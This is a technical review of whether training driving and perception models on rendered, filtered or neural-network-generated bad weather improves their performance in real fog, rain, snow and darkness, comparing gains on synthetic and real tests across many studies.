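Many newer planners drive in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Bench2Drive, a common set of CARLA tests, has 220 routes. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists heavy rain, dense fog and night among the conditions. However, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) points out that the routes are only about 150 m long and include towns where the models trained. That paper's model completed 72% of the routes successfully, but this overall figure mixes the effects of weather, traffic and road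 layout.

*Fail2Drive* (2026) is better designed to isolate a single change. It has 100 pairs of CARLA routes. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one adds something unfamiliar. Success rates fell by an average of 22.8% on the routes with additions. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on driving models that combine vision and language, says the additions include strange obstacles, crossing animals and fully blocked roads. None of the benchmark's four categories is devoted to weather, but the same pairing would work for comparing clear and foggy drives.

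*Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) includes CARLA tests only in heavy fog and night glare. In fog, success rates differed by about 45 percentage points between the two set-ups compared. The researchers processed the camera images before passing them to the driving network and did not change its weights, so this was not a test of retraining.

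For vision-language models, some of the weather evidence still comes from recorded frames. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) measures how far such a model's planned path was from the recorded one, averaged over three seconds. The error was 0.69 m on clear images and rose to 0.94 m with the strongest darkness filter, 0.92 m with snow and 0.82 m with fog. With rain, the error fell slightly as the filter got stronger, from 0.79 m to 0.75 m, so the rain filter's severity levels don't reliably show how difficult the images are for this model.

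### Evidence from real roads

Bewley, Rigley and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, trained a network to steer a real car using steering commands from a simulator only. The network learned to translate simulated images into realistic ones and back through a shared internal representation, which it also used to choose steering commands. The researchers trained it on about 60,000 simulated images with commands and 58,000 real images without any. They also pushed the simulated car off course at random so that the network would learn to recover.

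They tested it on a 250 m private country road at 10 km/h. In the table, a steering error of 1 equals the maximum steering angle, and the balanced error gives more weight to bends.

| Steering method | Average error on recorded real images | Balanced error | Distance between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight ahead | 0.019 | 0.093 | 23 m |
| Trained on simulated images only | 0.265 | 0.272 | 9 m |
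| Trained on simulated images translated to look real | 0.059 | 0.045 | 28 m |
| Full system with a shared code | 0.081 | 0.087 | none in 3 km |

Driving straight had the smallest average error because most of the recorded steering was close to zero, but a safety driver had to step in every 23 m. The balanced error was also misleading, because it was lower for a network that needed help every 28 m than for the one that needed none.

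Bewley and colleagues also tested their network on quiet streets in Cambridge in sunny, overcast and rainy weather, but they don't report separate scores for each condition. They kept the simulator's weather fixed during training. Their success therefore shows that a network can transfer from simulated to real images, but it isn't evidence that training on artificial weather helps.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) ran a much closer test in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They had a version of DAVE-2 steer a Volkswagen Passat along a 450 m public street with parked cars, three curves and no lane markings. They trained one copy of the network on 292,000 ordinary images from this street, and another on the same images plus a distorted version of each, with the type and strength of distortion chosen at random.

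Both copies learned from the same drives, so new scenery and extra recovery training can't explain a difference between them. These were two of the main doubts about the 2025 lane-keeping results. Each copy drove the street three times in each condition.

| Real condition | Runs completed, ordinary training | Runs completed, trained with distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
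| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Outside normal conditions, the retrained network completed all 12 runs and the ordinary one completed 1. Luck in individual runs can't explain a gap that large, although the experiment compares only one network of each kind. In normal conditions, the retrained network also steered with about 30% less jitter, whereas jitter had increased in the 2025 experiment.

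Lambertenghi and colleagues take the results as a sign that simple distortions help even when they don't closely match real effects. But their distortions included raindrops, sun glare and a splatter pattern, and they did not retrain a copy of the model without these. The wet road had no obvious counterpart among the distortions, but the difference there was three completed runs against one, which could easily be chance.

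The tests also took place on the same street as the training drives, though in winter instead of autumn and with different parked cars. At 20 km/h, a 1-degree heading error makes the car drift only about 0.1 m per second, so the network had nearly three times as long to correct a mistake as in the example at 15 m/s.

The researchers also used the same car to check whether errors on recorded frames matched failures on the road. They distorted its live camera images and compared the resulting failures with the ordinary network's errors on a recorded drive. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 1 would mean identical order. None of the five most harmful combinations of distortion and strength on recorded frames was among the five most harmful on the road. Glass blur caused small errors on recorded frames but made the car oversteer at the three highest strengths. A raindrop filter caused errors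 more than three times as large on recorded frames, yet the car finished the route with the filter at full strength. The researchers did not test the fog filter on the road because it needed 288 milliseconds per image and the limit was 33.

Very little of the evidence on steering and planning comes from real bad weather. Not counting runs with mud, the retrained Passat completed nine runs on a wet road, with raindrops or in sun glare, covering about four kilometres in total. It did not drive in fog, snow or darkness.

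## Filtered, stylised and rendered images tested on real weather

Researchers have used real bad weather more in testing detection and segmentation than in testing steering, because the first two can be tested fairly on stored photographs. In the experiments below, they generally train a network on clear photographs, retrain it on altered ones, and compare the two versions on recordings of real fog, rain, snow or darkness.

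A simple way to express the result is the share of the weather loss that retraining recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}}{C_{\text{before}} - B_{\text{before}}}$$

$B$ is the network's score in bad weather and $C$ is its score in clear weather. A share of 0% means retraining did not help, and 100% means it recovered the whole loss. The clear and bad-weather recordings usually show different streets, though, so part of the "loss" may not be due to weather. A retrained network may also have improved everywhere, so its clear-weather score matters too.

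### Photographs repainted as paintings

Michaelis and colleagues ran an early comparison of this kind in 2019. Adding repainted copies of the training photographs had already helped their detector on the 15 common corruptions. They repeated the experiment on BDD100K, training only on clear-weather photographs before testing on rain and snow, and only on daytime photographs before testing on night scenes.

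| Test images | Kind of test | AP, ordinary training | AP, with repainted copies | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 corruptions | pixel filter | 12.2 | 17.2 | 21% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thinnest fog | rendered | 30.2 | 32.2 | 32% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, medium fog | rendered | 25.1 | 29.9 | 42% |
| Foggy Cityscapes, thickest fog | rendered | 18.7 | 26.2 | 42% |
| BDD100K, rain | real | 27.6 | 28.0 | loss too small |
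| BDD100K, snow | real | 23.6 | 24.2 | 14% |
| BDD100K, night | real | 21.5 | 22.5 | 12% |

The repainted copies helped in every row and barely changed the scores on clear and daytime photographs, so the gains don't reflect a general improvement in the detector. But no gain on real images exceeded one point. The largest gain, 7.5 points in thick fog, was on clear photographs with fog added by software. In rain there was little to gain, because the ordinary detector had lost only 0.2 points on images that often show nothing worse than a wet road.

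Michaelis and colleagues conclude that performance on synthetic corruptions predicts performance on natural ones. In their results, the two change in the same direction but by different amounts.

Repainting every training photograph, leaving no originals, lowered AP from 27.8 to 20.9 in clear weather, from 23.6 to 18.7 in real snow and from 21.5 to 16.8 at night.

### Rendered fog and real foggy streets

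In 2017, Sakaridis and colleagues tested models trained on rendered fog on images of real fog. Their test set, Foggy Driving, has 51 photographs they took with a phone around Zurich and 50 from the web. They labelled 33 of the 101 images in detail and the rest coarsely.

Their first network, Dilation10, had trained on 2,975 clear Cityscapes photographs and scored an mIoU of 34.9 on the real foggy photographs. After about six more epochs on 498 photographs with rendered fog, it scored 37.8. Its score on the ten most frequent classes, which include roads, cars and people, rose from 52.4 to 57.4.

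The original training set already included the 498 photographs, so new scenery cannot explain the gain. Extra training might explain some of it, since the researchers did not retrain a copy of the network on the same photographs without fog. The gain also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. The retrained network scored 37.8 when the learning rate shrank during training, but only 34.4, slightly worse than before retraining, when the rate stayed constant.

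Fog density mattered less, unless the fog was very thick. Training with a visibility of 600 m gave an mIoU of 37.6, compared with 37.8 for 300 m and 36.1 for 150 m. Sakaridis and colleagues infer that the real photographs mostly show light or medium fog. Hahner and colleagues also tried visibilities of 100 m and 50 m, and some of the resulting networks did worse in real fog than networks with no fog training. This is probably because such thick fog completely hides many distant objects that are still labelled, so the network is trained to find objects it cannot see.

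For object detection, Sakaridis and colleagues retrained Fast R-CNN, a predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and tested it on the 33 carefully labelled images. Retraining with the lightest fog raised AP for cars from 30.5 to 35.3, but AP for people stayed at 10.3. The average over all eight classes rose from 11.1 to 11.7. With slightly thicker fog, that average did not change.

#### Borrowing labels from clear weather

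A larger gain came from photographs that nobody had labelled in detail. Sakaridis and colleagues had a clear-weather network label 20,000 additional Cityscapes photographs, then added fog and trained on the foggy versions with the same labels. This works because both versions show the same scene and the network makes fewer mistakes on the clear one.

This experiment used RefineNet, a newer segmentation network. Its mIoU on the real foggy photographs was 44.3 without fog training, 46.3 after training on the 498 labelled foggy images, and 49.7 after training on the 20,000 as well. Some of the last 3.4 points may come from training on many more streets rather than from the fog, because no copy of the network was trained on the same 20,000 photographs without added fog.

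The choice of network affected the scores much more than the fog training did. PSPNet, also trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 24.0 on Foggy Driving in early trials, about 20 points below RefineNet.

#### Fog in computer-generated streets

Hahner and colleagues compared training on Foggy Cityscapes with training on their own computer-generated images of foggy streets. They retrained RefineNet and a lightweight network, BiSeNet, and tested them on two sets of real photographs, Foggy Driving and 40 images from Zurich. Both networks did better on both test sets when trained on the computer-generated images. Training on a mix of two computer-generated images for every Foggy Cityscapes image often did better still.

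The generated collection is about 50 times larger, so Hahner and colleagues repeated the training with only its first 498 images. The advantage remained, and some of these networks beat those trained on the full collection. The researchers attribute the advantage to better fog. Another possible explanation is that the generated streets were new to both networks, which had already trained on the clear versions of the Cityscapes photographs.

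### Rendered rain and real rainy streets

In 2020, Tremblay and colleagues tested three networks on real rainy images from nuScenes: YOLOv2 for detection, PSPNet for segmentation and Monodepth2 for depth estimation. They rendered rain onto 1,000 clear photographs for each task and retrained the networks in stages, at 25, 50 and then 100 mm per hour. Starting with heavy rain, or with random amounts, had failed to produce a working network.

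They also tried images that a neural network had made to look wet, with and without rendered rain on top. In the table, higher scores are better for detection and segmentation, while depth is given as squared relative error, so lower is better.

| Training | Detection, clear | Detection, rain | Segmentation, clear | Segmentation, rain | Depth error, clear | Depth error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
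| No retraining | 32.5 | 16.3 | 40.8 | 18.7 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Rendered rain | 33.5 | 19.7 | 39.0 | 25.6 | 3.15 | 3.54 |
| Generated wet look | 32.3 | 18.1 | – | – | 2.89 | 3.40 |
| Wet look and rendered rain | 30.6 | 19.7 | – | – | 3.01 | 3.29 |

Retraining on rendered rain recovered about a fifth of the detection accuracy lost in real rain (3.4 of 16.2 points) and about a third of the segmentation accuracy lost (6.9 of 22.1 points). These shares are rough because the clear and rainy images show different places and traffic. The samples are also small. The 609 rainy images for detection come from 15 short drives, and the segmentation scores come from 25 clear and 25 rainy images that the researchers labelled themselves.

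The detector's 1,000 retraining photographs came from drives it had not seen, so new scenery could again have helped. Its clear-weather score rose by one point, which suggests the general benefit was modest. Adding the generated wet look lowered the clear-weather score by two points and improved detection in rain no more than rendered rain alone did.

Rendered rain alone did not improve depth estimation. Monodepth2 learns by using its depth estimates to reconstruct one video frame from the next, then comparing the reconstruction with the actual frame. A rain streak is gone by the next frame, so it causes a mismatch that no depth estimate can remove. Training on wet-looking images with rendered rain lowered the error in real rain from 3.53 to 3.29.

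Retraining helped the same detector far more in rendered rain. At 200 mm per hour, twice the heaviest rain in its training, its score rose from 20.4 to 31.0, compared with 34.6 in clear conditions before retraining. That recovered about 75% of the score lost to rendered rain, compared with 21% in real rain. Segmentation showed the opposite pattern, gaining only two points in rendered rain of 100 mm per hour (52.0 to 54.0) but nearly seven in real rain. That difference may not mean much, because there were only 25 real images.

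The gap between 75% and 21% is unsurprising, because the nuScenes recordings show drops on the lens, which the renderer omits, but not the streaks it draws. Why the detector improved at all is less clear, though it may have learned to cope with lower contrast or partly hidden objects, which occur in both rendered and real rain. Tremblay and colleagues call the improvements on real images "still quite modest".

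### Cleaning the image instead of retraining the network

Engineers could also leave the network unchanged and remove the fog or rain from each image before the network processes it. Sakaridis and colleagues tested three haze-removal methods on their real foggy photographs: a neural network called MSCNN, the dark channel prior, and non-local dehazing. The dark channel prior relies on the observation that most pixels in a clear photograph are dark in at least one of the three colours, so a region without such pixels is probably hazy. When they retrained Dilation10, they applied whichever method they were testing to the training images as well.

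| Haze removal | mIoU, no fog training | mIoU, retrained on rendered fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| MSCNN | 34.7 | 37.1 |
| Dark channel prior | 29.9 | 37.4 |
| Non-local | 29.3 | 36.6 |

Without retraining, haze removal never helped, and two of the methods lowered the network's score by five points or more. Retraining made up for that loss, but with the training fog used here (a visibility of 300 m), the network still did best on images with the fog left in. Haze removal with MSCNN scored slightly higher than no haze removal when the training fog was thinner (38.3 vs. 37.6 at 600 m) or thicker (36.9 vs. 36.1 at 150 m).

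The fog model introduced earlier shows why removing fog is harder than adding it. Solving it for the clear image gives

$$J(x) = A + \frac{I(x) - A}{t(x)},$$

where $I(x)$ is the foggy pixel, $A$ the colour of the fog and $t(x)$ the share of the object's light that gets through. Any error in $I(x)$, such as camera noise, is divided by $t(x)$ as well. With a visibility of 150 m, $t$ is about 0.14 for an object 100 m away, so the error becomes seven times larger. The software also has to guess $t$ and $A$ from the image itself. Adding fog has the opposite effect, because multiplying by $t$ shrinks whatever errors the clear photograph contains.

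People did not clearly prefer the cleaned images either. Sakaridis and colleagues showed online workers two versions of the same scene at a time and asked which was more suitable for safe driving. For the real foggy photographs, workers narrowly preferred images cleaned with the dark channel prior to the untouched ones, but they preferred the untouched ones to images cleaned with the other two methods.

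Tremblay and colleagues made a similar comparison for rain. They trained a rain-removal network on pairs of images with and without synthetic rain, then passed its output to the original detector and depth network. The detection score in real rain rose from 16.3 to 18.3, but retraining the detector raised it to 19.7. Rain removal worked better for depth, reducing the error to 3.09, compared with 3.29 for the best retrained network.

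The depth result probably has little to do with rain. Rain removal lowered the error even more on clear images, which had no rain to remove, from 2.96 to 2.25. Perhaps the cleaning network smooths images in a way that helps depth estimation. Cleaning also requires running a second network on every frame. Michaelis and colleagues point out that a method built for one kind of distortion usually doesn't work on others.

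### Filters tested at night and in rain

Pixel filters would be more convenient than rendering if they worked as well, because they don't need a depth map. Xie, Kong and colleagues tested such filters in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), using FCOS3D, a network that places three-dimensional boxes around objects in camera images. They trained it on daytime or dry nuScenes recordings, with and without the corruptions from their benchmark, RoboBEV. These include motion blur and filters for darkness, brightness, fog and snow, but not rain.

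The results are in nuScenes detection score (NDS), which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, e_k)\big)\Big]$$

Here mAP is average precision over all classes, and the five errors $e_k$ measure mistakes in an object's position, size, direction, speed and attributes, such as whether a car is parked.

| Training images | Test images | NDS without corruptions | NDS with corruptions |
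|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | 0.387 | 0.388 |
| Day | Night | 0.085 | 0.125 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.320 | 0.330 |

Xie and colleagues describe the night result as a 45.8% improvement. That is correct relative to the starting score of 0.085, but that score was so low that almost any gain would look large as a percentage. Retraining recovered 13% of the performance lost at night and 15% of the much smaller loss in rain.

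By this formula, the rise in mAP at night, from 0.016 to 0.027, accounts for only about 0.005 of the 0.039 increase in NDS. Nearly all the rest came from the size and attribute terms. With mAP this low, both versions of the detector missed almost everything at night, and neither would be usable in a car. In rain, more than half of the small gain in NDS came from mAP.

The same kind of training helped much more on synthetic tests. BEVFormer, another network in the benchmark, improved from 0.252 to 0.364 on images darkened by a filter and from 0.186 to 0.381 on images with snow added by a filter. Its score on ordinary images stayed at 0.517. Two of the five networks that Xie and colleagues retrained this way lost accuracy on ordinary images, and one of them, PETR, fell from 0.455 to 0.426. The networks were tested on the same corruptions they had trained on, which Xie and colleagues warn defeats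 the purpose of the benchmark.

They also argue that the gains at night and in rain show that their filters are realistic. This doesn't follow, because training on photographs restyled as paintings also improved Michaelis and colleagues' detector at night, and those images don't realistically imitate darkness.

### Which rendered images are worth using

The studies described so far used one or two ways of simulating bad weather. Assion and colleagues compared 35, using the A-BDD images described earlier, which cover seven effects at five strengths each. They began with a DeepLabv3 segmentation network trained on BDD100K, which had an mIoU of 61.4 on that dataset and 50.67 on real rainy images from ACDC. The difference reflects unfamiliar cameras and streets as well as rain.

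The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for 30 epochs on each of the 35 sets. The averages below come from the scores they list for each set.

| Rendered effect | Average mIoU in real rain | Best of five strengths | Worst of five strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain streaks under a grey sky | 51.76 | 52.09 | 51.41 |
| Wet street, with lens drops at the two highest strengths | 51.14 | 51.56 | 50.67 |
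| Low sun and shadows | 50.98 | 51.31 | 50.68 |
| Grey sky only | 50.86 | 51.22 | 50.31 |
| Puddles | 50.65 | 50.84 | 50.41 |
| Dense fog | 50.17 | 50.71 | 49.30 |
| Streaks, wet street, lens drops and fog together | 49.86 | 50.76 | 48.37 |

The best set raised the score by 1.4 points. The average over all 35 sets was 50.78, a gain of 0.1 points, and 11 sets left the network worse than before. These figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers kept whichever of the 30 epochs scored highest on the same rainy images that they used for the final result. Some classes improved more than the mean. With the best set, walls, traffic lights, buses and motorcycles each improved by more than 10% in relative terms.

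The most complete imitation of rain gave the worst results, worse even than images of low sun. Its heavier versions may not have looked like rain. Assion and colleagues trained a separate network to recognize the weather in real photographs, and it labelled more than 91% of the images at the three highest strengths as fog.

#### Choosing images by resemblance

Engineers could avoid a lot of training if they could predict which images will help. Assion and colleagues suggest using FID, which measures how differently two sets of images activate a standard network. Across the 35 sets, those with a lower FID from the real rainy images tended to produce higher scores after fine-tuning (correlation −0.77). A similar measure based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, had a weaker correlation of −0.53.

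The FID correlation depends heavily on the sets least like real rain. Nine of the 35 sets had an FID above 130, most of them with dense fog or heavy combined effects. Without those nine, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about +0.2, so closer resemblance no longer goes with better results. The set closest to real rain, which had the strongest puddle effect, gained only 0.2 points, and 21 sets were closer to real rain than the one that worked best. FID therefore looks useful for rejecting poor images but not for finding the best ones. Siedel and colleagues had similar trouble when using FID to choose generated images.

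#### A check that mirror images provide

The company behind A-BDD, neurocat, also ran a test with a control that most of the other studies lack. In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024), Hammam, Sreedhar and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN on 2,000 clear photographs from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a European driving collection. They tried adding rendered rain and, as the control, mirror images, which contain no weather. They tested on 1,000 clear photographs and 1,000 real photographs tagged as rain, which ranged from wet ground to a downpour.

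| Training images | mAP, clear | mAP, real rain | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs | 0.245 | 0.221 | 0.024 |
| With mirror images | 0.257 | 0.233 | 0.024 |
| With mirror images and rendered rain | 0.259 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Each photograph grouped with three rendered rain versions | 0.263 | 0.239 | 0.024 |

The last method recovered 75% of the loss in rain, by the formula at the start of this section. But the detector's score rose by 0.018 in both rain and clear weather, so the gap between them stayed the same. Mirror images alone provided two thirds of the gain. Rendered rain usefully added variety to a small training set, but there is little sign that it helped the detector with rain in particular.

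Hammam and colleagues report a much larger improvement for segmentation. On real rainy images from ACDC, mIoU rose from 0.374 to 0.536, while on clear Cityscapes images it fell from 0.728 to 0.648. The training set contained 300 ACDC images and 2,075 Cityscapes images. Hammam and colleagues do not say what weather the ACDC images show or whether the baseline network also trained on them. If it did not, much of the gain could come from adapting to ACDC's camera and streets.

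### Synthetic and real gains compared

The table below gives scores before and after retraining. Where a clear-weather score is available, the figure in brackets is the share of the drop from that score that retraining recovered. The scores use different scales, so only the shares can be compared between rows, and only roughly. In the three detection studies that tested in both real and artificial conditions, the share was smaller in real conditions: 12–14% compared with 21%, 21% compared with 75%, and 13% compared with 42%. The segmentation results are less consistent, and the largest gains come from the studies with the weakest controls.

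| Source and task | Synthetic test | Real test | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michaelis and colleagues, detection | 15 corruptions: 12.2 to 17.2 (21%) | Snow: 23.6 to 24.2 (14%); night: 21.5 to 22.5 (12%) | Tests use different datasets |
| Tremblay and colleagues, detection | Rain, 200 mm per hour: 20.4 to 31.0 (75%) | Rain: 16.3 to 19.7 (21%) | Real rain from only 15 drives |
| Tremblay and colleagues, segmentation | Rain, 100 mm per hour: 52.0 to 54.0 | Rain: 18.7 to 25.6 (31%) | Only 25 real rainy images |
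| Sakaridis and colleagues, segmentation | Better at most fog densities | Fog: 34.9 to 37.8 | No copy retrained without fog |
| Sakaridis and colleagues, detection | – | Fog: 11.1 to 11.7 | Only 33 real images |
| Xie and colleagues, detection | Darkness filter: 0.252 to 0.364 (42%) | Night: 0.085 to 0.125 (13%) | Different networks in the two tests |
| Xie and colleagues, detection | – | Rain: 0.320 to 0.330 (15%) | Very small gain |
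| Assion and colleagues, segmentation | – | Rain: 50.7 to 52.1 at best, 50.8 on average | Best epoch chosen on the test images |
| Hammam and colleagues, detection | – | Rain: 0.221 to 0.239 (75%) | Equal gain in clear weather |
| Hammam and colleagues, segmentation | – | Rain: 0.374 to 0.536 | ACDC images in the training set |

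## Weather generated by neural networks

A neural network can learn what bad weather looks like from photographs, instead of calculating how fog or rain affects light. It can then add things that many renderers leave out, such as wet roads, reflections and drops on the lens. But it may also redraw the rest of the picture, so a labelled car can change shape or vanish.

### Learning from unmatched photographs

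The ideal training material would be pairs of photographs of the same street and traffic in sun and in rain. Such pairs are almost impossible to collect because the traffic moves on before the weather changes. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, needs only two unmatched collections of photographs, one taken in clear weather and one in bad weather.

It trains two generators, $G$ to add weather and $F$ to remove it. It also trains two discriminators, one per collection, to tell real photographs from generated ones. Each generator's loss falls when its discriminator mistakes its output for a real photograph. With this loss alone, $G$ could turn a clear street into a completely different rainy one. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which is low when a round trip through both generators returns the original picture:

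$$L_{\text{cycle}} = \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\lVert F(G(a)) - a \rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\lVert G(F(b)) - b \rVert_1\big]$$

Here $a$ is a clear photograph, $b$ is a bad-weather photograph, and the double bars add up the absolute differences between pixels. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{GAN}}(G) + L_{\text{GAN}}(F) + \lambda L_{\text{cycle}},$$

where the two GAN terms come from the discriminators and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the round trip.

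After training, engineers give $G$ a clear photograph and reuse its labels for the output. The loss doesn't guarantee that the labels still fit, because it compares only the images at the start and end of the round trip. $G$ could almost erase a distant car if faint traces remained from which $F$ could restore it.

The discriminators can also reward changes that have nothing to do with weather. If all the rainy photographs come from one city in autumn, an image can score higher for showing bare trees or that city's buildings. How often this happens is unclear, but the blur in Tremblay and colleagues' wet-looking streets had a similar cause.

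### Diffusion models guided by a photograph or by maps

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, software adds noise to a picture in many small steps,

$$I_t = \sqrt{1-\nu_t}\; I_{t-1} + \sqrt{\nu_t}\;\varepsilon,$$

where $I_t$ is the picture after step $t$, $\nu_t$ is the strength of that step and $\varepsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The network learns to reverse these steps. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new picture that fits a written description. Left to itself, it would also invent a new street layout, so the old labels would be useless.

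One solution is to give the model the original photograph and an instruction. Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025) used instructions such as "Add dense fog to the image" in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*. To limit unwanted changes, they used a low guidance scale, the setting that controls how strictly the model follows the instruction.

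Another solution is to give the generator maps of the scene. *AtteConDA* (Noguchi, 2026) extracts three from each photograph: the class of every pixel, the relative depth and the edges. The generator receives these maps and a description of the new weather and time of day. Using several maps helps because each omits some information. A class map, for example, shows which pixels belong to a car but not which way the car is facing. The maps can also conflict, so *AtteConDA* scores them at each point of a 64-by-64 grid and uses only the highest-scoring map there.

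Some labels can become wrong even if the generated image keeps the street's exact shape. Noguchi advises rechecking any that depend on visibility, time of day, how slippery the road is, whether a sign is readable or what a traffic light shows.

### World models that produce whole videos

A driving world model is a video generator trained on large amounts of driving footage. It generates many frames together, which helps keep puddles and snow consistent between them.

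*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts from labels instead of a photograph. Software draws the lanes, road edges, traffic lights and boxes around vehicles as a simple video. A language model rewrites the scene's caption for rain, snow, fog or another time of day. The world model then uses the simple video and the caption to produce a realistic video of 121 frames, about four seconds long. The labels should fit the realistic video because it is generated from them, but the buildings and the look of the vehicles are new.

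Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, edit existing videos instead. They had no matching clear and bad-weather videos, so they made the missing half of each pair in three stages:

1. An image editor removes the weather from the first frame of a real bad-weather video, and an existing world model extends the clear look to the other frames. RealWeather learns to turn this artificial clear video back into the real one.
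2. RealWeather adds weather to real clear videos and learns to reverse the change.
3. It uses this new ability to make more realistic clear versions of the bad-weather videos, then trains on adding weather again.

Whenever RealWeather learns to add weather, its target is real footage. The third stage also reduces mistakes with sun glare, which the earlier version sometimes turned into unnatural rain or snow.

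| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Do the original labels stay valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | one clear photograph | the same scene with weather | usually assumed, not guaranteed |
| Diffusion editor (InstructPix2Pix) | a photograph and an instruction | an edited photograph | only after checking for lost objects |
| Diffusion with maps (AtteConDA) | class, depth and edge maps, and a description | a new picture with a similar layout | only partly, since objects often change |
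| World model built on labels (Cosmos-Drive-Dreams) | drawn lanes and boxes, and a description | a new video | by design, if the model draws everything |
| World model that edits video (RealWeather) | a video and a description | the same drive in other weather | intended, with some remaining changes |

### Erased cars, invented buildings and flickering rain

The simplest way to check generated images is to look at every one. Gurbindo and colleagues edited 4,247 clear photographs for each type of weather and removed the edited images with missing objects or unrealistic effects. They discarded 30% of the images for fog, 19% for rain, 11% for snow and 3% for night. Fog may be the hardest case because a car erased by the model can look much like one hidden by fog.

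Ren and colleagues automated the check with a vision-language model that looks for disappearing objects, distorted shapes and sudden jumps. It rejected only 3% of the videos, but that doesn't necessarily mean they had fewer errors. The printed instructions tell the model to examine the video but don't mention the labels, so it could easily overlook a labelled car that was missing from the start.

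Ning and colleagues reduce such errors during training. A segmentation network finds the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the input video $v$ and the output video $\hat v$, and RealWeather receives a reward for overlap:

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\,\text{IoU}\big(M_k(v),\,M_k(\hat v)\big)$$

Here $M_k$ marks the pixels of one type of object and $w_k$ sets its importance. This training raised the average overlap from 0.54 to 0.69. A perfect score may be impossible, since real fog would hide some objects too. For that reason, RealWeather runs without a weather description when the reward is calculated, so the original weather mostly stays in place. The reward therefore doesn't directly test the foggy or snowy videos that engineers would use.

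A model can also invent details when it removes weather, because it has to fill in whatever the weather was hiding. Ning and colleagues instruct their image editor not to add buildings in areas that fog had covered.

AtteConDA's scores show how serious the problem can be. Noguchi ran an object detector on 3,048 real photographs and on the versions AtteConDA made from them, then compared the two sets of detections. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.107. If precision and recall were equal, only about one object in nine would match. Some mismatches may be detector errors, because the detector can miss objects in a dark or snowy picture. DGInStyle, an earlier method guided only by a class map, scored lower (0.079), although it preserved the pixel classes better.

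Choosing one map at each point raised F1 from 0.089 to 0.107. However, an earlier version without this feature scored 0.137 after half as much training. These figures contradict Noguchi's statement that object preservation improved steadily with training. It is therefore unclear whether choosing between the maps protects objects.

Flicker is most likely when software edits each frame separately, because a puddle can then move from one frame to the next. Ning and colleagues measure consistency by comparing how the edit changes neighbouring frames. RealWeather scored 0.91, and the other video methods scored between 0.83 and 0.90. Flicker matters little for a detector that handles one image at a time, but it could cause errors in a model that tracks objects or estimates their speed.

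A subtler risk is that a network learns to recognize the generator's flaws. Nagano, Fujii and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance*, address this problem in general image recognition by recording which parts of a picture the generator changed and penalizing the classifier for relying on them. This method would be hard to apply to weather, which changes almost every pixel, including those of the objects to be recognized.

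### Realistic pictures are not necessarily useful ones

RealWeather's main results are about how realistic its added weather looks. A vision-language model rated this from 1 to 5, using real driving videos for comparison. RealWeather averaged 4.99, compared with 4.82 for the next-best method. The source videos were real, but the ratings came from another neural network, and a score so close to the maximum leaves almost no room to measure further progress.

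Realism can also conflict with keeping the scene intact. Wan2.1-VACE, a general video editor, changed the scene's structure least but scored only 2.24 for realism, largely because it added too little weather. A method can therefore preserve the labels by barely changing the image.

Neither Ning and colleagues nor Noguchi trained a driving model on the generated images, so their results do not show whether the images help in real weather. Measuring image quality may be a poor substitute for training and testing a model. In *FogDrive* (2026), which used rendered fog, two standard measures of image quality (PSNR and SSIM) did not predict how useful images were for object detection.

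RealWeather's slow speed could also limit its use for training. It produces 2.5 frames per second on eight high-end graphics processors, so an hour of video at 25 frames per second would take ten hours to generate.

### Traffic signs with snow from a video editor

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, did train classifiers on generated weather. They used a network similar to CycleGAN that can produce many versions of snow or rain for each traffic sign. For training, they tried a random version, the worst of ten random versions, and a version adjusted step by step to make the classifier fail.

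At the highest severity of snow, all three methods reached about 76% accuracy, compared with below 70% for ordinary training and about 55% for AugMix. In the heaviest rain, ordinary training scored 57.9% and AugMix 29.7%. The generated versions scored between 59.2% and 62.8% with the generator set to severity 5, and up to 70.2% at severity 2.

The weather in the test is synthetic, although Martínez-Martínez and colleagues call these conditions realistic natural corruptions. *CURE-TSR* (2017), the paper on the dataset, says the dataset's creators used Adobe After Effects, a video-editing program, to add the snow and rain to both real and computer-generated street scenes. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019), which describes the videos that the signs come from, says the creators set the five severity levels by eye.

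The generator probably learned from the same After Effects snow and rain that the researchers used for testing, whereas AugMix contains nothing designed to look like either. The researchers also left out AugMix's usual consistency loss. Their results show that a network can learn to imitate a known effect and that the imitation can help a classifier, but they are not evidence about real snow.

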